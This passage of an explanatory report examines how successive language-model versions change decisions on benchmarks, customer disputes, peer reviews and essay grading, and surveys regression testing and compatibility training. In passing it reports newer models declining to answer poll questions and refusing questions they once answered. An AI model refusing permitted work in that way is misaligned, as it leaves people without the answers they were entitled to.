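Chen and colleagues found a more extreme case in 2023. They asked GPT-4 to write short programs and return only the code. The share that ran and passed its tests without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version added formatting marks around the code. With those marks removed, the June version did better than the March version, with 70% of its programs passing compared with 52%.

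A format error can still decide a case. If the licensing office's software looks for the word "APPROVE" at the start of a reply and treats anything else as a refusal, it will refuse every applicant when a new version begins its replies with a sentence of explanation. The office could fix that by changing its software or its prompt, without going back to the old version. A change in how the model interprets "relevant experience" would be harder to notice and fix.

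### Which version to trust in a dispute

These results can be put into the formula for q, the chance that the new version is right in a disputed case. If improvements stand in for positive flips and regressions for negative flips, the knowledge questions give the following for the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5:

$$q=\frac{8.2}{8.2+5.0}\approx 62\%$$

That is above the 60% threshold for an office that gives fairness half the weight of correctness, but below the 67% threshold for one that weights them equally. The estimate comes from only 66 questions, 41 that improved and 25 that regressed, so its 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 73%.

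On the instruction prompts, the switch from GPT-5.5 to Sol gives the opposite result:

$$q=\frac{6.7}{6.7+13.3}\approx 33\%$$

The confidence interval runs from about 23% to 46%, so the old version is the better choice even if fairness is given no weight. But this result depends on strict scoring. Under loose scoring, average accuracy hardly changed, so q would probably have been close to one half.

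A reliable regression differs slightly from a negative flip. If a model's share of right answers to a question falls from 95% to 70%, the question has regressed, but the new version still usually gets it right. The single answers that Xu and Wu drew at random show actual flips, with some noise. There were 27 corrections and 20 new errors in the first switch, and 25 corrections and 47 new errors in the second, so q is 57% for the first and 35% for the second. The new version still does better than the old one in the first comparison and worse in the second, but 57% is below the 60% threshold.

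### Different denominators for the same flips

Researchers compare negative flips with several different totals. Take the earlier example of a switch that raises accuracy from 90% to 91% on 10,000 applications and produces 200 negative flips. The old version was right about 9,000 applications, and the new one is wrong about 900. The same 200 flips can give four very different figures:

| Negative flips compared with | Calculation | Result |
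|---|---|---|
| All cases | 200 / 10,000 | 2.0% |
| Cases the old version got right | 200 / 9,000 | 2.2% |
| Cases the new version gets wrong | 200 / 900 | 22% |
| Flips expected if errors were independent | 200 / 810 | 25% |

Yan and colleagues and Sheng and Lu use the first two measures. The third, negative flip impact, appears in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), which found that up to three in ten of a new model's errors were ones the old model had not made. The example shows that this figure and a rate of 2% could describe similar switches, even though the first looks more alarming.

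The last row is the relative negative flip rate, a second measure from Yan and colleagues. They introduced it because a model can't have more negative flips than errors, so raw rates are hard to compare between easy and hard tasks. If the two versions' errors were independent, the new version would miss 9% of the 9,000 cases the old one got right, or 810, but the actual number is about a quarter of that.

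Some papers count the answers that stay right instead of the ones that flip. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) describes backward trust compatibility, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In the example it is 97.8%, and higher is better. Leaving out easy questions also changes the denominator. Cacioli's 254 deteriorations for Qwen are 12.7% of all the questions but 39.0% of those left after the exclusions.

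### Questions with no single right answer

Every flip rate requires an answer key, and Echterhoff and colleagues point out that such rates miss changes from one wrong answer to another and from one acceptable answer to another. They argue that the first kind matters because people learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes. The second kind may matter more for an institution. If a rule allows either of two readings, a new version of the model could reverse every decision about ships' boilers without a single negative flip.

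Chen and colleagues tested how often answers change when no answer is correct by giving the models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. Running the March version twice changed only 2.8% of its answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the difference. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March but only 22.1% in June, because it had begun to decline to give opinions. A licensing office would need a plan for applications that the new version of its model declines to decide.

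Opinion polls are still very different from permit decisions, because a poll records a model's opinions, whereas an official applies a rule to a file and has to justify the result. Researchers who study judgments of that kind often use human decisions as the answer key. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) did so in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, where successive models graded how well a passage answers a search query. A newer model can then appear to regress just because it applies the grading criteria more strictly than the human graders did.

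## Real disputes and grading tasks decided again by newer models

In several 2026 studies, researchers had successive model versions judge the same customer complaints, conference papers or exam essays under the same instructions. These tasks call for judgment and resemble permit applications more than benchmark questions do. Most have no agreed answer key, so researchers can rarely tell whether a changed decision is a correction or a mistake. But they can still tell whether a new version is stricter or more lenient than the old one.

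### Ninety-nine customer disputes

Lemon is a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange whose customers complain about unauthorized withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. It sends some of these complaints to Kleros, an online service where a panel of randomly selected jurors decides each case. In July 2026, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean of Kleros reported in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* how AI models decided 99 of these disputes. Every model received the same instruction files and the same decision rules as the human jurors.

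Claude Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer in 14 of the 99 cases. Its successor, Opus 4.8, decided 88 cases the same way, a churn of 11%, but ten of the 14 customers who won under Opus 4.7 would have lost under Opus 4.8. Only one case changed in the customer's favor, so customers' wins fell from 14 to 5 and the company's win rate rose from 86% to 95%. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer three times, which is closer to Opus 4.8's total than Opus 4.7's was.

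Ast and colleagues read the models' reasoning in the changed cases and found that Opus 4.8 applied the burden of proof more strictly. It required customers to prove their claims from the documents they had submitted, and it read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favor. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the customer to the payment. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer, citing a strong case of fraud. Opus 4.8 found Lemon's defense weak but held that the customer had not proved Lemon at fault, since a data breach at another company was a more likely explanation.

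Both versions judged Lemon's evidence to be poor. They differed on who should lose when neither side can prove much, and a written rule can settle that in advance. If the licensing office's rule stated whether applicants must prove that their experience is relevant, a new version would have less room to change the answer. This explanation relies on the reasons the models wrote, which may not be what determined their decisions. In Posner and Saran's experiment, the model kept citing precedent that no longer affected its decisions.

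### Testing for a one-sided change

Ast and colleagues report no repeat runs, so some of the eleven changes may be variation from run to run. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If the two versions were equivalent and only chance separated their answers, each changed case would be as likely to move toward the customer as toward the company. The eleven changes would then behave like eleven coin tosses, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as ten to one, in either direction, would be

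$$2\times\frac{\binom{11}{10}+\binom{11}{11}}{2^{11}}=\frac{24}{2048}\approx 1.2\%$$

This calculation, called a sign test, needs no answer key, so the licensing office could apply it to any list of changed decisions. If all the changes go the same way, six bring the probability below the usual 5% threshold (2/64, or 3.1%), but five leave it at 6.3%.

More erratic decisions by the new version would not explain the result either. The company had won 85 cases and the customers 14, so if Opus 4.8 had reversed one decision in nine at random, about nine of the reversals would have helped customers and only one or two would have helped the company.

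It is harder to say how many of the eleven changes the new version caused. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose remedies for consumer complaints and made the same decision about 97% of the time when given the same text again. At that rate, about three of Lemon's 99 cases would change by chance. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude models repeated 97.5% to 98.8% of their answers to moral questions after two to four weeks, but a GPT model repeated only 85.6% after a few days. With that much variation, about 14 of 99 answers would change without a new version. Eleven is therefore more than one would expect from a Claude model by chance, if Claude is about as steady on financial disputes as on moral questions.

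The experiment also covers only one company. Nobody independently established who deserved to win, so the ten losses could be corrections. Opus 4.7 decided 14 cases for the customer, which was closer to the human jurors' total than ChatGPT's three, but the jurors may have been too generous.

The authors also have an interest in the subject, since Ast founded Kleros, George directs its research and Dean sits on its supervisory board. They suggest having a panel of models decide each dispute, much as Kleros's jurors do, so that individual leanings average out. Their figures give this idea limited support. Two of the three models they tested rarely favored the customer, so a majority vote would have done so in only four to seven cases.

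### Peer review by successive models

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), a larger experiment that did include repeat runs, found much bigger shifts. Twenty models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, before the conference decided on them. The models rated each paper from one to four, and Guo counted a three or four as favorable. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 gave favorable ratings to 62% and Opus 5.5 to 10%. Ninety-five papers went from favorable to unfavorable, and none went the other way. Favorable ratings fell similarly between Gemini models on 60 papers, from 68% under Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% under Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

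Random variation between runs explains little of this. When Guo reran each of the four versions on a smaller set of up to 24 papers, one to five papers switched between favorable and unfavorable.

Telling the model how many cases to approve did not correct such a shift when Guo tried it. Guo added to the prompt that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions and that roughly the top 30% should receive a three or four. On the smaller set, Opus 5.5 stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6 rose to 92%, so the gap between them widened. A model that sees one paper at a time may have little basis for judging whether that paper belongs in the top 30%.

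Guo also tested whether Opus 5.5 found more faults than Opus 4.6 or judged the same faults more severely. He removed the scores and recommendations from both models' reviews, then had each model rate the critiques without seeing the papers. The share of favorable ratings was 35 percentage points lower for Opus 5.5's critiques than for Opus 4.6's. When the critiques were rewritten in neutral language, Opus 5.5's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6's. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample of these weaknesses against the papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6.

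Much of the new severity therefore came from closer reading. The licensing office could likewise refuse more people if a new version detected more gaps in applicants' certificates, even if it interpreted "relevant experience" exactly as before. Whether those refusals were right would depend on how complete a file the rule requires. The office may never have had to decide that, because its earlier model missed the gaps.

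The two Opus versions agreed more about which papers were stronger than about which were good enough. On 57 papers, the percentiles they assigned had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. Two runs of a single version reached 0.87 or 0.94. When the top 30% of each version's own ranking was accepted, the two versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their raw ratings. A conference with limited places can choose papers this way. A licensing office can't easily do the same, because an applicant who meets the rule should get a permit however many others have better records.

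### Newer versions are not always stricter

Opus 4.8 was much stricter than Opus 4.7 with Lemon's customers, but no stricter with conference papers. In Guo's smaller set, the share of favorable ratings rose from 46% to 54%, a difference of about two papers. A new version can be stricter with customers who have to prove a claim without being stricter about everything, so an institution can't rely on another's results to predict how its own decisions will change.

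Exam marking provides clearer cases of a new version being more generous. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model marked every essay three times. The panel included five pairs of older and newer models, and the average mark shifted by more than chance would explain in all five:

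| Older model | Newer model | Change in average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally able year groups would conclude that the second group wrote much worse. The correlation between each model's marks and human marks would not have revealed the problem on its own. It stayed between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve models, because correlation measures whether two markers put essays in a similar order, not how high their marks are.

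Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the assumption that newer models judge more harshly by having three pairs of open-weight models score research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and Gemma 4 was not clearly stricter than Gemma 3 on the main set. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each.

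The results also show that rankings can only partly keep decisions consistent. When the model version changed, between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% dropped out of that group. A research fund that awarded a fixed number of grants would keep the same approval rate but replace more than a third of its winners.

The evidence from hiring and content moderation is less direct. *HALF* (2025) found that acceptance rates in résumé screening ranged from 19% for OpenAI's o4-mini to about half for DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama models, but it compared rival models rather than successive versions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 1.2%, but these were refusals to discuss something with users, not decisions about which posts a platform should remove.

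### Search results graded under two prompts

Unlike Kleros, Yu and colleagues could compare each decision with a human grade. People had graded, from zero to three, how well thousands of passages answered search queries, and successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models graded them again. Every model used two prompting methods, UMBRELA and EXAM. UMBRELA prompts the model for a grade directly. EXAM has the model rate how well the passage answers each question on a fixed list for that query, then derives the grade from those ratings.

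The UMBRELA prompt's agreement with human graders fell most in the upgrade from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. In the 2019 collection, the share of passages with matching grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6%, while with the EXAM prompt it rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. An office that had tested both prompts before the upgrade and kept UMBRELA, the better one, would have been using the worse one afterward.

Yu and colleagues report an UMBRELA regression rate of 28.0% for the 2019 and 2020 collections together. That must be a share of all passages, because losing only 28% of the old version's correct grades could not have reduced agreement so much. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini misgraded nearly half of the passages that its predecessor had graded correctly. It corrected its predecessor's grade on about 7% of all passages, so when only one version matched the human grade, it was the new one only about a fifth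 of the time.

As with the conference papers and essays, GPT-5 Mini seems mainly to have used the scale differently, rather than to have become that much worse at telling good passages from bad. The correlation between its grades and the human ones fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 in the 2019 collection, and hardly at all in the 2020 one. Smaller updates caused fewer losses. For example, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash under UMBRELA turned 2.3% of grades from right to wrong.

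To measure random variation, Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash version three times on the 2019 passages. The share of grades that matched the human ones had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 percentage points. Chance therefore can't explain the changes in Gemini's totals, but individual grades may still have changed in opposite directions and canceled out. They did not run this check on GPT-5 Mini.

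To find out why newer versions misgraded passages that older versions had graded correctly, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new reasoning in almost 12,000 such regressions within the Gemini Flash line. Under UMBRELA, the most common cause was giving too much weight to one keyword or aspect of a passage (31%), followed by interpreting the criteria too strictly (14%). Under EXAM, a third of the regressions came from grading slightly relevant passages as irrelevant. In another 18%, the model assessed the passage soundly but gave a grade that contradicted its assessment. If a licensing office's model had that problem, the office would refuse applications while giving reasons that supported approving them.

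These percentages are rough because the prompt told Gemini 3.8 Flash that the newer version had failed and asked it to explain why, so it would probably have named a fault even where the human grade was debatable. Gemini 3.8 Flash also belongs to the model line it was assessing. The researchers checked 50 of its explanations by hand and found them consistent with their own reading.

### How much human officials disagree

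An institution that worries about churn may already have officials who disagree at least as much as two model versions do. In the United States, people who are refused disability benefits can eventually appeal to one of about 1,500 administrative law judges. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal agencies, analyzed 3.3 million of their decisions from 2007 to 2015 (*Social Security Disability*, 2017). It estimated that a typical claim had a 42% chance of success before a strict judge (5th percentile) and an 88% chance before a lenient one (95th percentile). The Social Security Administration assigns cases to judges largely at random, so differences between the claims are unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the data didn't record how severe each disability was.

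Asylum decisions vary as much or more. GAO estimated that, for applicants with the same average characteristics, grant rates varied across immigration judges by 47 percentage points when people applied on their own initiative and by 57 points when they applied as a defense against deportation.

The gap between the strictest and most lenient judges is a poor comparison for the gap between two successive model versions, since most pairs of judges differ by less. If the disability judges' allowance rates roughly follow a bell curve, two judges picked at random would differ by about 16 percentage points on average.

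| Decision-makers | Cases | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Customer disputes | 9 points |
| Two disability judges picked at random | Typical benefit claim | About 16 points |
| Disability judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles | Typical benefit claim | 20 points |
| Disability judges at the 5th and 95th percentiles | Typical benefit claim | 46 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | Conference papers | 52 points |

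By this measure, the change for Lemon's customers would have been smaller than the usual difference between two disability judges, and the change in paper reviews is larger than the difference between a very strict judge and a very lenient one. The nine points look small partly because customers rarely won to begin with, but they would have lost almost two-thirds of their wins.

Gaps in approval rates also understate disagreement, because two judges or two models can approve the same share of cases but different ones. Nobody can measure from these records how often the judges would disagree on the same file, because each judge decides different files. This can be measured in peer review, where several people rate the same paper. Across 36,464 ICLR submissions, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. The two Opus versions agreed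 far more about which papers were stronger, with a correlation of 0.73, although the comparison is loose because the human reviewers used a four-point scale and the models gave percentiles.

Some human decision-makers disagree much less. For a set of American school essays, Sunkavalli found that the average marks of two trained raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the averages of eleven models spanned 15% to 33%. The raters could still disagree about a particular essay, but neither was noticeably stricter overall. An office that trains its staff to apply a common standard should judge a new version of its model by that standard, because almost any change would seem acceptable compared with the differences among asylum judges.

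Officials and model versions differ most in how their disagreements are spread across cases. Strict and lenient judges work at the same time, so a claimant's result depends partly on which judge they happen to get, but replacing one of 1,500 judges hardly affects the national allowance rate. A licensing office that uses a single model applies the same strictness to everyone, so an applicant's result doesn't depend on that kind of luck. But when the office changes the model, every later applicant faces the new level of strictness, with no more lenient decision-makers to balance it.

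Human courts can also shift in one direction. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that 279 US immigration judges were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, out of 735 serving at the end of fiscal 2024. Denial rates also rose among judges who stayed. Of 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, with a median increase of 28 percentage points. Changes in immigration policy and in the mix of cases probably account for some of that increase. By contrast, the 52-point fall in favorable paper reviews occurred between two versions of Claude Opus, released seven months apart, that reviewed identical papers with the same prompt.

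## Regression testing and training a new model to agree with the old one

A licensing office has to run its own past cases through a new version of its model before switching, because other institutions' results are a poor guide to how that version will treat the office's applicants. Software engineers call this a regression test and have long used it on ordinary programs, which usually give the same output for the same input. Language models often don't, so the office has to adapt the test. If the results change too much, whoever trains the model may be able to train the new version to agree more closely with the old one, though few institutions can do this themselves.

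### Running a regression test

The office first chooses a fixed set of past applications on which to test every later version of the model. The set should include extra borderline applications, which the office can find by looking for cases where the old version's answer varied between runs or officials disagreed. Decisions on these applications are more likely to change. Sheng and Lu compared questions that an old model answered correctly but an updated one got wrong ("flipped" questions) with questions that both answered correctly. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, the old model had been less confident about a randomly chosen flipped question than about a randomly chosen unflipped one 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the update. On programming problems the figure was only 44% to 70%, where 50% is chance. Because low confidence doesn't reliably predict which answers will change,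 the set needs routine applications too.

Adding extra borderline cases to the test file makes the test more sensitive but distorts the overall churn rate. Suppose one application in ten is borderline, but borderline cases fill half the file. If the new version changes 20% of the borderline decisions and 1% of the routine ones, churn in the file is 10.5%. Among real applicants it would be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.9%.

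Both versions then decide each case several times. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 coding prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models and found that answers to the same prompt could pass every check in one run and fail in another. Three runs per version are too few to establish that a particular decision has changed. Even if the old version approves an applicant all three times and the new one refuses all three times, Fisher's exact test gives a 10% probability of a split that extreme arising by chance. Five runs each reduce that to 0.8%, but among several hundred cases a few could still appear to have changed by chance, so ten runs are safer. For 300 cases and two versions, that means 6,000 requests.

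The office should decide how much change it will accept before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to set the limit just above the amount of change the new version produced. Chishti and colleagues propose a "production contract" that sets a separate limit for each kind of risk, with any update that exceeds a limit held back until someone has reviewed it. Checking only average accuracy is not enough, because it would have led an office to accept six of the nine switches that Xu and Wu compared, despite their regressions.

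Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and they list how to set thresholds as an unsolved problem. The licensing office can calculate one with Perry's formula. If the office gives fairness half the weight of correctness, the new version should be right in at least 60% of disputed cases.

Churn can stay within its limit even if every changed decision goes against the applicant, so the office should also apply the sign test to the changed decisions. It should then repeat the comparison for each group that might fare differently, such as older applicants or those with foreign certificates. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also includes measures of bias in the comparison with the old baseline, and recommends rerunning the test whenever the model, the prompt or the supporting documents change.

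Next, someone should read every changed decision, preferably without knowing which version gave which answer. Reading separates a new interpretation of the rule from a formatting fault, and may reveal a pattern, such as work at sea, that doesn't show in the totals. An office with fifteen changed decisions in a file of 300 can read them all, but a very large service has too many to read. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had to replace the model behind a question-answering system handling 5.3 million interactions a month. The team used a limited number of human judgments to calibrate automated scores, then compared candidate models on those scores.

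Finally, the new version can decide live applications in parallel while only the old version's decisions count. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, mention that Tesla compares software versions this way and calls it "shadow mode". A parallel run can expose problems that a frozen file misses, such as those with new kinds of application. The run has to end when the provider retires the old version. With 60 days' notice and 10,000 applications a year, the office could compare the versions on about 1,600 live cases if it started on the first day.

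### How many cases are enough

The size of the file depends on how rare a change the office wants to catch. If the new version changes a share *f* of decisions, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains at least one changed decision is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If the new model changes 2% of decisions, a random sample of 149 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one changed decision. A sample of 100 would miss all of them 13% of the time.

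If none of 300 decisions changes, the true rate of change is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one change in 95% of such samples. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases. Even so, 1% of 10,000 applications a year is 100 people. The limit is also higher for small groups. If only 30 of the 300 applicants have foreign certificates, finding no changes among them rules out only rates above about 10%, and the office would need to add more of their files to the test.

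One changed decision shows that changes happen, but not how often. If 6 of 300 decisions change, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

These calculations assume a random sample, so in a weighted file they apply to the borderline and routine cases separately. They also assume that the office has already ruled out variation from run to run. If a model changes 3% of its answers each time it is rerun, a single run of 149 cases will almost certainly show at least one change even if the version is the same.

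### Teaching a new model to avoid new errors

Much of the research on making model versions agree predates today's language models and used small classifiers. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that versions should agree because people learn when to trust a model. They imagine a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to the hospital. She has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors on elderly patients, and she keeps relying on it for them.

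They tested the idea with online workers who played a game. In each of 150 rounds, an AI recommended whether to label an object defective, and the worker either accepted the recommendation or paid to find out the answer. Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it introduced errors on kinds of object the AI had previously got right, they did worse than with no update. The same could happen to an official at the licensing office who has learned which of the model's draft decisions need checking.

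To discourage new errors, Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L_c=L(h_2)+\lambda\cdot\mathbf{1}[h_1(x)=y]\cdot L(h_2)$$

Here h<sub>1</sub> is the old model, h<sub>2</sub> the new one and y the correct answer. The second term is zero unless the old model was right, so a mistake on a case that the old model got right counts 1 + λ times as much as any other mistake.

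Without a penalty, agreement can be very poor. Bansal and colleagues trained one model to predict hospital deaths from 200 examples and another from 5,000. The second was better overall, but it was right on only 40% of the cases the first had got right. With the penalty, they could make the models somewhat more compatible with little loss of performance, but beyond a certain point the loss grew.

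### Training on the old model's outputs

In distillation, a new model learns partly from the outputs of another model, its teacher. Developers often use it to make a small model imitate a large one. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, made the old model the teacher. For each training case, the new model's target mixes the correct answer y with the old model's probabilities g(x):

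$$\text{target}=\lambda\,y+(1-\lambda)\,g(x)$$

Suppose the correct decision is to approve, the old model gave approval a probability of 30%, and λ is 0.6. The target is then 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 30%, or 72%. The new model still learns to approve, but with less confidence than it would from the correct answer alone. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a mixture of this form is the most accurate way to keep churn below a chosen limit.

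The main experiments used old models trained on 1,000 examples and new ones trained on 2,000. They compared the lowest churn each method could reach without being less accurate than ordinary retraining. Distillation reduced churn from 6.3% to 4.4% on a dataset for predicting people's income, and from 52% to 29% on a dataset of small photographs.

Echterhoff and colleagues adapted distillation to language models. Their method adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specializes a model for one task, to the new model and trains it. Training compares the adapter's predictions with the correct text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the adapter predicts the right token, training moves its output closer to the new model's. If it doesn't, training moves its output closer to the old model's.

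Between Llama 1 and Llama 2, the adapter reduced negative flips on a multiple-choice test of language understanding from 10.3% of all questions to 6.1%. It also raised the new version's accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, which explains part of the improvement, because a model that makes fewer errors overall tends to make fewer new ones. But negative flips also fell as a share of the new version's errors, from 38% to 30%. The adapter did little when the new version was far better than the old. Between Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, for example, it removed only 2% of the negative flips on math problems and lowered accuracy by three points. Echterhoff and colleagues also didn't test pairs of versions that split text into tokens differently, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3.

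Later papers cover other kinds of update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers that gain new categories at each update. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures negative flips when someone replaces the search tool that supplies a model with documents. It also describes an earlier method that blends the weights of the old and new models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) studies models that learn to decline unanswerable questions, and describes a way to stop them from refusing questions they used to answer correctly. An office has a similar problem if its new model declines too many applications.

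### Keeping both models

Adam and colleagues leave the new model's training unconstrained and keep the old model running beside it. Their simplest method uses the answer of whichever model is more confident. This can't add negative flips to those the new model already makes. They also prove that it doesn't lower accuracy if both models are perfectly calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The method fails when the new model is wrong and more confident than the old one.

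Two refinements did better. One accepts the new model's answer only if that model is more confident both at the end of its training and on average during it. The other trains a small network to combine the two models' outputs, and part of that training pulls it toward the old model's answers. The table shows negative flips as a share of all cases. An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained models, here up to seven.

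| Method | Income prediction | Film reviews | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 2.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Distillation | 1.3% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Ensembles | 1.3% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| Choice by two confidence scores | 0.7% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Network combining both outputs | 0.8% | 2.0% | 0.6% |

All of these methods were at least as accurate as ordinary retraining. But keeping both models doubles the cost of each decision, and a customer of a commercial provider can do it only until the provider retires the old version.

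### Predicting which decisions will flip

If an institution could tell which decisions were likely to be negative flips, it would not need to run both models on every case. It could use selective fallback, sending only those cases back to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested whether the models' own behavior can be used to predict negative flips well enough to do this. They used six pairs of open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, and set the last pair apart because its new version was so much stronger. The table gives negative flips as a share of the cases the old version got right.

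| Update | Average gain in accuracy (points) | Flips, MMLU-Pro | Flips, hard math | Flips, short programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 4 | 29.3% | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 6 | 29.1% | 20.0% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 7 | 28.3% | 55.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 9 | 27.4% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 20 | 24.7% | 17.7% | 12.9% |
| Llama 2 to 3 | 29 | – | – | – |

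Some of the warning signals come from a single model. They are its confidence in its answer, the gap between its two favorite options, and how widely its attention spreads over the text. Others compare the two versions:

- output divergence, the difference between the probabilities they give to the answer options;
- likelihood drift, how much more probable one version finds a written answer than the other does;
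- token divergence, the difference between their probabilities for the likeliest next tokens, averaged over an answer;
- representation drift, the difference between their internal representations of the same text.

The new model's confidence is easy to compute, so another signal is worth having only if adding it predicts negative flips better than confidence alone does. Sheng and Lu therefore fitted a simple statistical model that predicted these flips from confidence, then added one signal at a time. On cases not used for fitting, they measured how often the statistical model ranked a random negative flip as riskier than a random case that stayed right.

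On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone ranked the pair correctly 82% to 85% of the time, and adding the gap between options or the spread of attention rarely helped. Likelihood drift added about six to eight percentage points on hard math for three of the five main updates, and two to ten points on the larger set of programming problems for four of the five. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several usually did no better than using the best one alone.

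Output divergence looked almost perfect on multiple-choice questions because Sheng and Lu ran this test only on questions that the old version had answered correctly, where any different answer is a negative flip by definition. But an institution doesn't know which of its pending cases the old version would get right. When Sheng and Lu repeated the analysis on all the MMLU-Pro questions, confidence ranked the pairs correctly only 59% to 63% of the time. Likelihood drift declined less in a few cases, such as Llama 3 to 3.1 on short programs, where it fell only from 74% to 72%.

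A simulation of selective fallback then sent the riskiest 10% of cases to the old version. Choosing cases at random would have caught about 10% of the negative flips.

| Update and task | Flips caught by a cross-version signal | Flips caught by confidence | Change in accuracy with the cross-version signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school math | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, short programs | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
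| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval programs | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Fallback undoes corrections as well as errors. In the Llama example, it repaired eight negative flips and lost eight positive ones. The only clear gain was for Gemma, where it repaired five negative flips and lost two positive ones among 164 problems. Sheng and Lu also chose these signals after seeing the results, so an institution that had to choose them in advance would probably do worse.

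### Who can use these methods

Most of the methods require control over training or access to a model's internal values, which customers of commercial models usually lack.

| Method | What it requires | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Past cases and access to both versions | Any customer, until the old version retires |
| Penalty for new errors, or distillation | Control over training | Providers and institutions that train their own models |
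| Choosing between models by confidence | Both models running, with confidence scores | Mainly institutions that run their own models |
| Compatibility adapter | The weights of both versions | Users of open-weight models |
| Fallback using Sheng and Lu's signals | Internal values from the models | Users of open-weight models |
| Sending every disagreement to a person | Both versions running | Any customer, until the old version retires |

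A lender that trains its own credit model could adopt the penalty for new errors the next time it retrains. A commercial provider could use distillation, but it has many customers and can't know how one licensing office reads "relevant experience". If the provider lets customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples, the office could fine-tune the new version on the old version's past decisions. It would have to repeat this each time the provider retires a model, because fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a new base model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that replacing a fine-tuned model changed a median of 693 lines of code in open-source applications, compared with 6 in those that only used prompts.

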